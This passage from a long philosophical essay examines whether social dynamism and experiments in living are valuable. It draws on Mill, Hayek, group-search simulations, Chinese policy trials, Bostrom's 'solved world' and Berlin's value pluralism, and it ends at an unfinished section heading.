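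Mill thought experiments in living would help people discover better ways to live and find ways that suit them. He admitted that few experiments would improve on established practice, but everyone else could copy the few that did. To get boots that fit, a man needs them made to his measure or a whole warehouse to choose from, and Mill thought people differed at least as much in character as in the shape of their feet. If discovery were the only benefit, a society could stop experimenting once it had found the best way to live. But if people differ as much as Mill supposed, there is no single best way, and each generation will need a range of lives to choose from.

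Mill's historical evidence is poor. He thought Europe had kept improving because its nations and classes took many different paths and rarely managed to force one another onto the same one, while China had made its people alike and stood still for thousands of years. But Chinese printers had movable type, and Chinese officials issued paper money, centuries before Europeans did either. He is more convincing about his own country, where fashions in dress changed once or twice a year but everybody changed together. A society can keep changing in this way without experimenting, because nobody goes on doing the old thing for comparison.

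### Mill's own life as a test

Mill had been the subject of an experiment himself. His father brought him up on the philosopher Jeremy Bentham's theory that pleasure is the only good and that pleasures differ only in amount. At twenty, Mill asked himself whether he would be happy if every reform he was working for came about. He realised he would not, and fell into a long depression. Wordsworth's poetry later helped him out of it.

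In *John Stuart Mill and Experiments in Living* (1991), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson treats this episode as a real test of Bentham's theory. Her standard, quoted in Schliesser's *On Robert Owen and the History of Experiments in Living* (2024), is that a conception of the good must let a person understand herself in a way that she finds compelling and that explains both her crisis and her recovery. Bentham's theory could not explain Mill's crisis and suggested no remedy. Mill's own later theory, which holds that some kinds of pleasure are better than others, could explain why reading Wordsworth had helped him recover.

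A follower of Bentham could reply that Mill was young and overworked, and that poetry gave him more pleasure than political economy had. One life cannot settle that, and more lives may not either, since people need some standard of goodness to judge the results. Anderson argues that experience can still count against a theory without a neutral standard. Someone who has sincerely tried to live by a theory may find that she cannot go on, and that a rival theory explains why. This gives her a good reason to drop the first theory, although it does not prove the second.

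### The uses nobody can foresee

Mill's experimenters mostly learn about their own lives, but Hayek was more interested in what everyone else gains from them. In *The Case for Freedom* (1960), an excerpt from *The Constitution of Liberty*, he argued that people benefit mainly from freedoms they never use. A freedom that only one person in a million uses may matter more to the rest than one they all use. Nobody knows beforehand who that person will be, so everybody has to be free to act. A majority cannot choose for her, because it can agree only on things that somebody has already tried.

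A government therefore cannot keep the benefits of freedom by allowing only the experiments it expects to go well. Hayek imagined a society that permitted nothing that looked wasteful by the best available knowledge. Its people might eventually predict the result of everything they did and never be disappointed. Their civilisation would then stagnate, because nothing would happen that they could learn from.

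Hayek accepted that people would use their freedom for many things that others dislike, and that some people would fail through no fault of their own. He expected the good uses to outweigh the bad. He offered no calculation, but a simple one shows what the balance depends on.

### When does a trial pay?

Suppose a known way of life gives each generation 50 units of whatever makes life good. An untried one has a 10 per cent chance of giving 80 and a 90 per cent chance of giving 30. A generation that tries it can expect 0.1 × 80 + 0.9 × 30 = 35, which is 15 less than the known way gives. If the trial fails, the next generation goes back to 50. If it succeeds, every later generation gets 80, and a 10 per cent chance of an extra 30 is worth 3 to each of them. So on average the trial breaks even after five later generations, and each generation after that gains another 3.

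A longer future justifies longer shots. If p is the chance of success and T is the number of later generations, the trial pays when

p > 2/(3T + 5).

With five later generations, p must be more than 10 per cent, as before. With a hundred, p need only be more than about 0.7 per cent, so a society that expects to last should be willing to try many things that will almost certainly fail. It should also look for small improvements, because over enough generations their benefits can outweigh the expected loss from the trial. If success meant 51 instead of 80, this would take 179 later generations, or about 5,000 years.

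The whole generation does not have to take part. If one person in a hundred tries the new way, the average loss across the society falls from 15 to 0.15, and later generations can still all adopt it if it works. The first of those generations can expect to gain twenty times that loss. Other small groups can try other things at the same time, and if twenty groups each have an independent 10 per cent chance of success, there is an 88 per cent chance that at least one succeeds. This is a good argument for many small experiments over one large one, and it is consistent with Popper's preference for piecemeal reform.

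But the example assumes that people can survive a failure and reverse it. Suppose some failures leave all later generations with nothing. If there is a 6 per cent chance of this, each later generation can expect to lose 3, which cancels the gain. Above 6 per cent, the trial produces an expected loss, which grows with the number of later generations.

People must also be able to tell whether the trial worked. If they mistake a failure for a success and keep the new way, each later generation loses 20. If they do this with more than one in six failures, the trial again does more harm than good, however long the future is. The example also counts every generation equally, although the first bears the harm of experimenting and later ones get the benefit. Mill's condition that people experiment at their own risk makes this fairer, but children born into an experiment have not volunteered for it.

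### Do varied groups search better?

So far each trial has been treated as independent, but real experimenters build on one another's results. Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, simulated this by placing 2,000 points on a circle and giving each a random value between 0 and 100. Simulated problem solvers search for high values, each using a rule made of three numbers, such as 1, 4 and 11. A solver with that rule checks the point 1 step ahead, then 4, then 11, moves whenever it finds a higher value, and stops when none of the three is higher. In a group, each solver starts where the last one stopped, and they take turns until none of them can find a higher value.

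With steps of up to 12, there are 1,320 possible rules. The ten that did best alone averaged 92.6 as a group, while ten rules picked at random averaged 94.5. With steps of up to 20, the random group averaged 96.1 and the group of top rules 93.5. The best rules resembled one another, so they got stuck at the same points, while a random group usually included a rule that could move on. The random group's rules were also nearly as good individually, since in one typical run the best rule scored 87.3 alone and the worst 84.3.

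Hong and Page added a theorem, which assumes that no solver always finds the best answer alone, and that wherever one gets stuck short of it, some other solver can move on. Ten years later, the mathematician Abigail Thompson showed in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* that the theorem is false as stated, because it can fail when two answers are equally good, and that the corrected version is trivial. If there are six solvers and fifty rolls of a die pick a group, the group will almost certainly include all six. If the die is rolled 10,000 times and only the best fifty picks are kept, they will almost certainly be fifty copies of the single best solver. In this model fifty copies of a program do no better than one, though fifty people could divide up the work. The theorem amounts to the fact that the first group beats the second.

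Thompson reproduced Hong and Page's result when she ran their simulation, but she disputed their explanation. When she built groups of ten rules that were as different as possible by Hong and Page's own measure, the groups did worse than the median of 200 random ones. She concluded that the benefit came from randomness, which computer scientists had long known to improve searches. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, a later replication, acknowledges that diversity may sometimes beat ability but finds that the models give no reliable evidence of when it does.

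The model is also a poor match for ways of life. The values on the circle are random, so a rule's success on one problem involves no understanding that would help with another, unlike an experienced teacher's success. Every solver also finds the same value at each point, while people who live differently often disagree about which life is better. It is still plausible that people who think alike get stuck in the same places, and that a society would miss something if it let only its most successful members experiment, though this work doesn't show how much.

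### How closely should experimenters watch one another?

If everyone can see everyone else's results, good ideas spread quickly, but so do merely decent ones. David Lazer and Allan Friedman simulated this with 100 agents in *The Network Structure of Exploration and Exploitation* (2007). Each agent's solution was a string of 20 binary digits. How much each digit added to the solution's score depended on several other digits, so there were many good solutions that no single change could improve. In each round, an agent copied the best solution among its contacts if that was better than its own. Otherwise it tried changing one digit. When all the agents could see one another, they improved fastest at first but soon settled on the same solution. When they were arranged in a line and saw only their neighbours, they improved more slowly but ended up with a better solution.

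Winter Mason and Duncan Watts tested this on people in *Collaborative Learning in Networks* (2012) and got the opposite result. In 256 online experiments, groups of 16 drilled for oil on a hidden map, and each player saw the results of a few others. Groups did better when their network let information spread quickly, even though the map had features that should have favoured slow networks. The players did not follow the simulation's fixed rule for when to copy and when to explore, and their choices depended partly on their network.

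A third study helps explain the disagreement. In *Partial Connectivity Increases Cultural Accumulation within Groups* (2016), Maxime Derex and Robert Boyd had groups of six people develop remedies in a computer game. The best remedies combined the products of two separate lines of research. In fully connected groups, people copied whoever was ahead and dropped the other line, so these groups never found the most complex remedies. Partially connected groups kept more variety, and some found these remedies.

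The best arrangement therefore depends on the problem. Fast communication helps when there is one rich oilfield to find, but some separation helps when the best answer combines ideas that develop separately. Ways of life are probably more like the remedies, because a new way of raising children can take decades to assess, and if everybody switches at the first good news, nobody will be left using the old way for comparison. But this is a guess, since the players in both experiments had a clear score and played only a short game.

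Mill worried that his contemporaries were too closely connected. He wrote in 1859 that people of different ranks and trades had once lived in different worlds, but now mostly read the same books and papers, went to the same places and shared the same hopes and fears. Koralus similarly worries that if AI assistants steer millions of people towards choices that a designer thinks good for them, people will do less of the decentralised trial and error by which societies learn. He would prefer assistants that ask questions and leave the judgement to the user. But even then, people who consult the same assistant may make more similar choices than people who don't.

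### What counts as success?

In all of these studies, the searchers could see the value of a solution directly. Ways of life have no such score and no price, and each of the obvious substitutes can mislead.

People can leave communities they dislike, as in the philosopher Robert Nozick's framework for many competing utopias. If few people leave a community when leaving is easy, it is probably doing something right. But a woman who would lose her family, home and livelihood by leaving may stay in a community she hates. People can also copy their neighbours, but they copy what they can see, and they may see a neighbour's house without knowing what the marriage is like. They can argue about which life is better, but the more articulate side may win. They can report how satisfied they are, but their answers may reflect years of adjusting their hopes to what they could get.

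Hayek suggested a harsher test in the FEE extract, where he wrote that the ultimate decision about good and bad comes through "the decline of the groups that have adhered to the 'wrong' beliefs". But survival is a poor measure of how good an experiment is. The Shakers, a celibate American sect, have almost died out because they had no children and ran short of converts, which is no evidence that they lived badly. Hayek himself warned against deriving our values from the fact that they evolved.

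The evidence is much better when several of these signals agree. In the early kibbutzim, the communal settlements of Israel, children slept apart from their parents in a children's house. The founders hoped this would free women from domestic work and raise a more cooperative generation. Many mothers argued against the practice, and some families left. One kibbutz after another moved the children home, and by the end of the 1990s the practice had disappeared. In 1994 the psychologist Abraham Sagi and his colleagues reported that 48 per cent of the infants they studied in children's houses were securely attached to their mothers, compared with 80 per cent of those in kibbutzim where children slept at home. The two kinds of kibbutz were alike in most other ways, so people could see the effect of this one practice.

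Robert Owen's experiments are harder to interpret. Owen ran a cotton-mill village at New Lanark in Scotland, where he gave his workers better housing, had children start work later and opened a school. Schliesser recounts that Owen made a large profit and declared his principles "applicable to all times, persons, and circumstances". But Owen published no data that would let others check this claim. He also had the village children taught his principles from an early age, so their approval would have been weak evidence for those principles. In 1825 he founded a community at New Harmony, Indiana, which fell apart within about two years. Owen blamed the selfish habits the settlers had brought, but Josiah Warren, a former resident, concluded that the community had left people too little independence.

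One trial could not settle that disagreement. The philosopher Ryan Muldoon, whose work Schliesser discusses, therefore sees social experiments as a continuous process in which groups with different values keep competing and a practice becomes justified over time. This is a reasonable hope for a long future, but people might not converge on the best way of life. They usually find it easier to agree that something has failed, as with the children's houses, than on what would be ideal.

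### Experiments run from the centre

Owen wanted the government to apply the principles of New Lanark to the whole nation. An authority that tests its ideas in one village first might seem to get the benefits of experiment without leaving everyone free to try things. China's government has tested policies locally on a very large scale. In *Policy Experimentation in China*, Wang and Yang (2021) identified 633 policies from 19,812 official documents that central ministries tried out between 1980 and 2020, usually in a limited number of places first. A carbon-trading scheme, for example, began in five cities and two provinces in 2011 and went national ten years later. About 54 per cent of the policies became national, so the government dropped many of them.

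The commission that oversees many of these trials says the sites should be representative. However, Wang and Yang found that in 80.7 per cent of the trials, the chosen sites were richer on average than the places left out. Local leaders with better prospects of promotion took part in more trials, and leaders who took part in a successful one were about 22 per cent more likely to be promoted. When a ministry got a new minister, provinces where he had once worked received about 29 per cent more of its trials. Places with recent unrest received fewer. Such political incentives could account for nearly half the bias towards richer sites.

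Local governments also tried harder during a trial, spending about 5 per cent more on the policy area being tested, especially if their leaders hoped for promotion. Other places did not raise their spending when the policy went national. Results from favourable places making an extra effort may therefore overstate how well a policy will work elsewhere.

The central government did not fully correct for this. To check, Wang and Yang looked at trial sites that happened to receive a windfall from land sales. The windfall had nothing to do with the policy's quality, but it made the policy more likely to go national. Policies that went national worked better in places that resembled the trial sites. The version published in the *Journal of Political Economy* (Wang and Yang 2025) kept the main findings. The government probably mistook some failures for successes, though we cannot tell whether it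 did so as often as the one time in six in the earlier example.

Such errors also arise without authoritarian rule. Wang and Yang cite American trials of energy-saving programmes and behavioural "nudges" that also had smaller effects once extended. But they cite other research that found much less bias towards unusual places among the American states that lead in adopting new policies. This may be because a state can try a policy without having to impress a superior, although Wang and Yang do not test that explanation.

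A central government could remove much of the bias by choosing sites at random and funding the same effort at each. It would still have to decide what to try. The Chinese trials include only policies that a ministry had endorsed, and the room for local initiative has since shrunk. In *Laboratories of Autocracy* (2026), Luo, Wang and Yang used millions of policy documents from 2004 to 2020 to show that a turn towards central control after 2013 reduced local adaptation, often at an economic cost.

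Perhaps the most valuable Chinese experiment of the last fifty years began without official permission. In late 1978, eighteen farmers in the village of Xiaogang secretly agreed to divide the collective's land among their households. This was illegal, so no ministry would have chosen Xiaogang as a trial site. The farmers expected that some of them might go to prison, so they promised to bring up one another's children. The next harvest was far larger, sympathetic provincial officials protected the farmers, and within about five years almost all of rural China was farming by household.

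## Is dynamism good in itself or only for what it brings about?

The farmers of Xiaogang divided their land because they were hungry, and the next harvest was larger. They also began to decide for themselves what to plant and when to work, which many people would call a gain even if the harvest had stayed the same. Someone could go further and say that a countryside where people keep trying new ways of farming is better than one where nobody does, even if the experiments don't help anyone eat better or have more say over their own life.

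Dynamism may be worth having for what it brings about, because it helps people find better things and correct errors. Philosophers call this instrumental value. Dynamism may be part of something valuable, namely people shaping their own lives. Or it may be worth having for its own sake, which philosophers call final value.

Goldstein and Salib argue for dynamism only on the grounds that it is useful. They leave open which futures would be best and ask which institutions are most likely to help people find good ones. They point out that nobody in the nineteenth century could have imagined that a coal miner might one day be an ultrasound technician, but markets and democracy brought this about. Their argument supports keeping those institutions only as long as they help people find better futures than the alternatives would. If dynamism is also part of a good life, or good for its own sake,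 people have a reason to keep it even when there are no better futures left to find.

### Growth, adventure and fun

The American philosopher John Dewey came closest to saying that dynamism is good for its own sake. "Growth itself is the only moral 'end'," he said in lectures in Tokyo in 1919. In the case of health, for example, he thought the good was the improvement a person needs now, and later the next one, rather than a state to reach and then keep. He complained that the utilitarians had cleared away many old ideas about the purpose of life but had kept the idea of a fixed end, pleasure. They therefore valued inventing and making things only for the enjoyment of the products, and saw work as an evil to minimize.

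Critics asked what people were supposed to grow towards, since a burglar can get steadily better at burglary. Dewey later replied that growth in one direction counts only if it helps a person go on growing in others, which a burglar's does not. This answers the burglary objection, but health is still an awkward example for Dewey. A doctor values a patient's recovery because being well is better than being ill. Once the patient is well, the recovery stops, and nobody regrets that. Dewey could rightly reply that a living person will always meet some new difficulty, but this makes growth valuable as a way of dealing with difficulties.

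The mathematician and philosopher Alfred North Whitehead counted adventure among the marks of a civilised society in *Adventures of Ideas* (1933), along with truth, beauty, art and peace. He thought that even a perfect achievement goes stale if people only repeat it, so a civilisation has to keep looking for new ones. "Perfection at a low level ranks below Imperfection with higher aim," he wrote. But he did not value change for its own sake. He thought a change was justified by the ideal it aimed at, and that people need a settled body of customs to start from before they can aim at anything. The one aim he thought justified itself was beauty, by which he meant roughly how well the parts of an experience strengthen one another. He valued adventure because experience becomes tame without it.

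The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote a series of posts about "fun theory" in 2008 and 2009 because he thought most utopias would be, in the words of LessWrong's *Fun Theory*, "mind-numbingly boring". In his summary of the series, *31 Laws of Fun*, he wrote that never having to work again sounds wonderful to a tired peasant but might not be much fun two months later. He wanted to replace drudgery with better challenges, not idleness. He also thought that a life should keep improving, because people get used to what they have, and should keep offering new experiences, preferably ones that teach something.

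Yudkowsky thought some kinds of novelty were not enough. He discussed Peer, a character in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* who lives inside a computer and has altered his own mind so that he loves carving table legs. Peer has made 162,329 of them and is looking forward to the next. He is happy, but he would learn very little from carving another.

Yudkowsky writes about what makes a life good, and a person could have most of what he describes in a society that never changed, as long as someone kept designing good challenges for her. So he and Whitehead both value dynamism for what it does for the people who live with it, and neither quite holds that it is good for its own sake.

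### Is it enough to be happy, or at rest?

Welfarists hold that nothing matters except how well individual lives go. If two societies contain equally good lives and only one is dynamic, a welfarist will say that neither is better. Welfarism therefore implies that dynamism is not good in itself, but it leaves open whether dynamism is part of a good life, because welfarists disagree about what makes a life go well. Some think that running your own life is part of what makes it go well. Others count only pleasure, and they could be satisfied with very little dynamism.

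In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) tests such views on a "solved world", where machines do everything so well that human effort no longer serves any practical purpose. At a minimum, its people could have permanent bliss. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* illustrates this with someone who walks through the woods at sunrise and feels the joy she felt at the birth of her first child, then feels a different joy on another walk that afternoon. If pleasure is all that counts, it doesn't matter that she never tries anything new.

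Other people have thought of the best life as one of rest or contemplation. Aristotle put contemplation highest, and thought that people who already know the truth spend their time more pleasantly than those who are still looking for it. This is almost the reverse of Postrel's view that the central value is learning. Bostrom has a homelier example. A person may get all she can out of Shakespeare after a few decades of study, but a nice cup of tea stays nice. The 162,330th cup, on her 200th birthday, may be worth no less than the one she had a century earlier. (The number is one more than Peer's table legs, presumably on purpose.)

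According to a leading theory by the philosopher Thaddeus Metz, a meaningful life has to produce something of value, which people in a solved world could not do. In a review of Bostrom's *Deep Utopia*, Hammerton (2024) explains that Bostrom thinks it may be enough to love and appreciate the good things around us. Hammerton objects that Bostrom neither defends this view against its rivals nor works out how much pleasure would make up for a loss of meaning.

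Whitehead called completely passive contemplation "a fallacious extreme", because purposes shape even what people see. A pedestrian, for example, looks at a street differently if she has to cross it. He may be right, but the purpose need not be new. Benedictine monks have lived by much the same rule for about 1,500 years, and their days are full of purpose. They also fit easily into a dynamic society, since nobody has to join them. So the ideals of rest give good reason to doubt that everyone needs novelty, but they do little to justify forbidding it to those who want it.

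### Would the best possible society need to change?

Suppose that people have reached a society that is the best possible in every way apart from dynamism, and that they know this. The example has to leave dynamism out because, if dynamism is good for its own sake, the best possible society would already be dynamic. It also has to assume knowledge, since people who were only 99 per cent sure would still have a practical reason to let a few of them try something else.

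In a society with nothing better left to find, dynamism is no longer useful. If it had much value in itself, people there ought to make some sacrifices to keep it, such as replacing schools that everybody loves with slightly worse ones for the sake of change. This is hard to believe, and the philosopher G. A. Cohen thought people had reason to keep valuable things even when they could replace them with better ones. It is easier to believe that the freedom to change would still matter, because people who choose to keep their schools are running their own society in a way that people forbidden to change them are not.

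Life in such a society could still be varied. Bostrom compares it to a "living kaleidoscope", in which the patterns keep changing although the rules stay fixed. The rules of chess have hardly changed in five centuries, and players still produce new games. But knowing everything might spoil some of the fun. Astral Codex Ten points out that weightlifting is exciting partly because nobody fully understands talent or training. If a computer could read a lifter's genes and predict exactly what she would lift in two years, there would be little point in holding the contest.

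### An inventive economy without people

Toner argues that an economy run by AI systems would not be truly dynamic if people were dead or had no influence over it, even if the AI systems founded companies, invented products, competed and learned from their failures. She borrows Bostrom's phrase for such a future, "a Disneyland with no children". In her view, human agency, people's ability to decide and act for themselves, is a core part of dynamism. She admits that Postrel doesn't write about this directly, but thinks it clear from Postrel's book that Postrel would not celebrate a world where rich corporations invented and competed while most people could not take part, which is similar to the AI economy. Toner warns that dynamists who don't require human agency end up siding with the accelerationists, who want as much technological activity as possible, whoever or whatever carries it out.

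Someone could accept all this and still say that the AI economy is dynamic but worthless. What the AIs are like matters more than which word we use. If they feel nothing and want nothing, the economy benefits nobody. If they have lives that can go well or badly, their freedom may count too, and the objection to the economy is then that people have lost theirs. Toner deliberately leaves aside the question of what the AIs are like.

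Her argument seems to depend mostly on agency. We can test this by imagining a society that has agency but not dynamism. A wise authority offers everyone a thousand good ways to live and helps them move from one to another, but forbids anybody to add to the list. Most people would find something they liked, and would have more control over their lives than most people have today.

*The Unimagined Good* (2026), by the physicist Michael Nielsen, describes how Joyce Roush, an American nurse, gave one of her kidneys to a stranger in 1999. The surgeon she approached was surprised, because every donor he had met was giving a kidney to a relative or friend. A 1971 paper in a psychiatric journal had reported that people viewed the idea of donating to a stranger as "impulsive, suspect, and repugnant". An authority that drew up a list of a thousand ways to live in 1990 would very probably have left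 this kind of donation out, so Roush might not have found what she wanted on it.

The fixed list therefore takes away one kind of agency, the ability to do something nobody has yet thought of or approved. Dynamism adds this ability to ordinary freedom of choice. It may matter a great deal to somebody like Roush. But if Hayek was right that most people benefit from such a freedom through the few who use it, much of its value again lies in what it brings about.

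### Change that is frequent but worthless

A shopping site that moves its buttons every month changes often but isn't dynamic, because nobody learns anything except where the buttons are now. A society of free and happy Peers who devote all their talent to table legs is a harder case. They criticise one another's work and adopt the best designs, so their society meets the full definition of dynamism. Suppose a second society makes equally good table legs to an old pattern, and its people enjoy their work as much and have as much control over it. If dynamism is good for its own sake, the first society is better, but it is hard to say what is better about it.

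New forms of cruelty are stronger evidence. Nielsen points out that people invent new kinds of evil as well as good. He cites Hannah Arendt's argument that the Nazis invented a new type of crime, the attempt to destroy a whole people, though he notes that there were precedents. Nobody thinks its novelty counted even slightly in its favour. If anything, the novelty made it worse, since Arendt also argued that a crime that has happened once is more likely to happen again.

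Someone who thinks dynamism is good in itself could reply that this is true only when people use it for something worthwhile. That view is consistent, but the worthwhile things and people's own agency then seem to explain nearly all of the value, so the case for dynamism is safer if it rests on them.

### Do people find their values or make them?

How long dynamism stays useful depends partly on metaethics, the branch of philosophy that asks what moral claims are and whether any of them are true. According to Nielsen, a sermon that the bishop Gregory of Nyssa preached in 379 contains the first known condemnation of all slavery, and almost everybody ignored it for the next twelve hundred years.

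If there are moral facts, Gregory had found one, and the people who ignored him were wrong in the same way that people were once wrong about the motion of the Earth. A society that lets people preach unusual views is more likely to find such facts. But this search can end. People who know that slavery is wrong don't need to try it again, and if they knew all the moral facts that mattered, they would have no more use for moral experiments. A superintelligence much better than people at finding moral facts might finish the search on its own.

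If people make or choose their values, the search cannot end in this way, because there are no independent facts about value to discover. The objection to an authority that fixed everyone's values for ever would be that it had chosen for everybody else, including people not yet born, who may have a claim to decide for themselves. The case for dynamism then depends on who chooses. But on this view, the belief that everyone should have a say is also a value that some people hold and others do not. A ruler who cares only about imposing his own ideals is making no mistake that anyone could show him, so the argument can persuade only people who already care what others want.

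Dewey does not fit on either side. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy* explains that he gave up the search for an ultimate end and looked instead for a method of improving our value judgements. In this method, people test a judgement by living by it and seeing what follows. Some judgements turn out better than others, but none is final.

Nielsen takes no position on whether there are moral facts, though he suspects that someone like Gregory was both making something up and finding an order that was already there. The history of kidney donation suggests that moral discovery could go on for a long time whether or not there are such facts. Surgeons first transplanted a kidney successfully in 1954, between identical twins. Until transplants were possible, nobody had to ask whether they should give a kidney to a stranger. New technology keeps raising questions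 like this, so people may keep facing new moral questions for as long as they keep inventing things.

### Could discovery run out?

Bostrom sets his solved world at technological maturity, when civilisation has developed almost every capability that physics allows. He expects the world to be most interesting, objectively, around the time machines become superintelligent, and perhaps to stay extraordinarily interesting for a decade or so. After that he expects a gradual fall to levels far below even the more stagnant periods of human history, since the most important discoveries may already have been made. The remaining science might need a particle accelerator the size of the Milky Way, as Astral Codex Ten puts it. Bostrom is less sure that people would exhaust art. If they did, he suggests, they could adjust their standards of what is interesting and learn to notice finer differences.

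Nielsen thinks there is far more left to find. In 1936 Alan Turing described a simple machine that could carry out any computation, which became the basic theory of computing. Nielsen's working notes *Maps of Matter* (2021) compare the belief that physics is nearly over with a belief that computer science ended in 1936. He told Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026 that people have spent the ninety years since Turing's work finding out what the theory allows. It already allowed public-key cryptography, which lets two strangers exchange secrets without first agreeing on a key, but nobody published the idea until the 1970s. Nielsen learned at school that matter had three phases, or perhaps four or five. Physicists have found many more, including superconductors and superfluids, and he expects them to start designing new ones. Even a complete theory of the fundamental laws would therefore leave physicists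 a great deal to discover and design within those laws.

The possibilities will not run out. There are 2<sup>1000</sup>, or about 10<sup>301</sup>, strings of 1,000 binary digits, and only about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms in the observable universe. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, argues that people will never invent most possible technologies, however long they explore, so it matters a great deal which ideas and institutions guide the exploration. But nearly all of the 1,000-digit strings would be useless as programs, so Bostrom could still be right that the best discoveries come early.

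Patel thought the exponential growth in the number of scientists was evidence of diminishing returns. Nielsen compared science to a dessert buffet at a wedding, where the best desserts go first but later guests may do better if somebody keeps bringing out new ones. His example was computer science, which grew out of obscure questions in logic and made it possible again for people to make major discoveries at twenty-one. He admitted that perhaps nobody understands very well why new fields keep opening up. Patel replied that deep learning is also a young field, but progress at its frontier already takes billions of dollars.

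Nielsen seems to be right that knowing the fundamental laws would not end discovery. It is much less clear that later discoveries would matter as much as the early ones, or that they would keep coming for long. The new fields of the past ninety years have kept people busy partly because people are slow, and a superintelligence might exhaust each new field in a week. Even if discovery never ended, machines might make every discovery long before a person could, leaving nothing for people to discover first.

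If there is as much to invent as Nielsen thinks, civilisations that develop separately should end up knowing different things. Patel concluded that they would gain a lot from trade, even in the very distant future. This would be a lasting practical reason to have many independent societies instead of one. Nielsen was more cautious. He said that people don't trade with chimpanzees, even though chimpanzees can do interesting things, and that a group much more powerful than its neighbours will often try to dominate them instead.

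## What would be lost under a single top-down order?

The powerful group that Nielsen fears might be kind. Suppose that one authority, human or AI, governs everybody. It has ended war, hunger and most disease, and it sincerely wants people's lives to go well, but nobody can challenge it or leave it. Bostrom sees advantages in a single highest decision-maker, who could stop rivals from forcing one another into races none of them wants. The case for dynamism is much stronger if people would lose something even under a ruler this good, and not only under a tyrant.

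### Mistakes with no second opinion

In 1957 a West German company began selling thalidomide as a safe sedative, and many pregnant women took it for morning sickness. Dozens of other countries allowed it. Frances Kelsey of the US Food and Drug Administration thought the evidence that it was safe was weak, and kept asking the company that wanted to sell it in the United States to provide more. By the end of 1961, a doctor in Hamburg and another in Sydney had separately linked the drug to babies with missing or shortened limbs. It harmed more than 10,000 children around the world, but very few in the United States.

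The officials who allowed the drug meant well. A world regulator might have been as careful as Kelsey, but if it had been as trusting as they were, no country would have escaped. Suppose that ten authorities each govern a tenth of humanity and have an independent 10 per cent chance of making some grave mistake. On average they harm a tenth of humanity, the same as a single world authority with a 10 per cent chance of error. But the single authority has a 10 per cent chance of harming everybody, while the chance that all ten make the mistake is one in ten billion. The single authority is safer when one country's mistake can ruin all the others, as an engineered plague might, because the chance that at least one of the ten makes it is 65 per cent.

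A wise ruler could pay people to look for its mistakes, but it would still decide which criticisms to accept. If it were wrong about what makes a life good, it would probably conclude that critics who said so were mistaken. Lizka (2025), in *Notes on dynamism, power, & virtue*, argues that decision-makers are especially likely to go wrong when nobody can check them, and describes seeing people seek influence for unselfish reasons and then not use it as they had said they would. These are one person's impressions, but they are relevant to a ruler who starts with good intentions.

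### Goods that cannot live together

Some things would be lost even under a ruler that made no mistakes. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued in *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958) that people pursue many ends, some of which conflict in principle. If a perfect society could combine everything good, nobody in it would face a painful choice, so the freedom to choose would lose most of its importance. Almost any means of creating that society would also seem justified. Berlin thought that certainty that such a society was possible had given some of history's worst persecutors a clear conscience.

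Berlin himself had once believed in a final harmony. In *The Pursuit of the Ideal*, an address that The New York Review of Books printed in 1988, he recalled that nearly all the great philosophers he read as a student shared three assumptions: every real question has one true answer, there is a reliable way to find it, and all the true answers fit together. Machiavelli made him doubt the third. Machiavelli wanted a strong state like the Roman Republic, which needs bold and proud citizens, and he observed that people who practised Christian humility would get trampled in it. He said that a state could not have both boldness and humility, though he did not deny that humility was a virtue. Berlin concluded that "some among the Great Goods cannot live together."

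On this view, values are more than a matter of taste. If one person likes coffee and another likes champagne, there is nothing more to discuss. But a modern reader can understand what the Homeric Greeks admired, and see that it was worth admiring, without wanting to live as they did. So a ruler who chooses one way of life for everyone gives up things of real worth, as well as disappointing some people's preferences.

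The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes many ambiguities in Berlin's account, and it is unclear how strongly the account counts against a single ruler. A single order could give Machiavelli's Romans one continent and his Christians another. This would settle many conflicts, but not those where both sides care about the same thing. Some parents want to raise their children entirely within one faith, while other people believe every child should learn about the alternatives, and the two rules cannot both apply to the same child. An open society has to make such choices too. Berlin accepted this and gave compulsory schooling as an example of a justified limit on freedom. But when many societies choose separately, they need not all give up the same thing.

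### Nowhere else to publish

In 1956 a Soviet journal refused to publish Boris Pasternak's novel *Doctor Zhivago*. Pasternak had given a copy to an Italian publisher, who brought it out in Milan the following year, and people smuggled copies back into the Soviet Union. A kind world order would presumably let Pasternak publish at home. But dissenters most need a place outside their ruler's control when they raise the subject their ruler least wants to hear about, such as whether it should rule at all.

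The economist Albert Hirschman, in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), wrote that people can respond to an organisation that is getting worse by leaving or complaining. Their complaints often carry more weight if they could leave. Under a single order they can only complain, because there is no other order to move to.

People might find it easier to move around under a single top-down order than they do now. Today's two hundred or so countries mostly keep one another's citizens out, and a world authority could open every border, so most people might gain more freedom of movement than they lost. But they would lose the chance to get beyond the reach of the highest authority. They might not need that chance for generations, but they would then need it badly.

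### Who would have ended slavery?

Benjamin Lay, a Quaker who lived in a cave outside Philadelphia, went to his church's yearly meeting in 1738 with a bladder of red juice hidden in a hollow book. He ran a sword through the book and spattered the slave owners with what looked like blood. The Quakers disowned him. Twenty years later they began to discipline members who bought or sold slaves, and in 1776 they forbade members to own any. Nine of the twelve men who founded the British campaign against the slave trade in 1787 were Quakers, and Parliament banned the trade twenty years later.

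Lay needed a printer (Benjamin Franklin) and a small community that could change its own rules before the rest of the country agreed, but he did not have to persuade a king. Frederick Douglass, who escaped from slavery in Maryland in 1838, needed somewhere to escape to. He published his life story in Massachusetts, and when this put him in danger of recapture, he went to Britain, where supporters raised money to buy his freedom.

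However, open societies were not always the first to abolish slavery or serfdom. The bey of Tunis, an absolute ruler, abolished slavery in 1846, nineteen years before the United States did, and the tsar freed Russia's serfs by decree in 1861. American slaveholders used the independence of their states to preserve slavery, and it took a civil war to end it. A powerful ruler who agreed with Lay could have freed the slaves much sooner. But the rulers of a well-meaning order founded in 1700 would very probably not have agreed with him. They might have fed slaves better, punished cruel owners, and considered the matter settled.

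The philosopher William MacAskill worries that people will avoid moral arguments if they expect to dislike the conclusions. Goldstein and Salib reply that avoiding them is risky, because a visionary who retreats to the desert to protect his beliefs may die there without passing them on. If he instead preaches to anyone who will listen, he may hear something that changes his own mind. They admit that this leads to progress only if open discussion favours true ideas over merely catchy ones. It also requires that people have to compete, since a ruler without rivals could ignore an unwelcome argument forever and lose nothing.

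### Deciding for people not yet born

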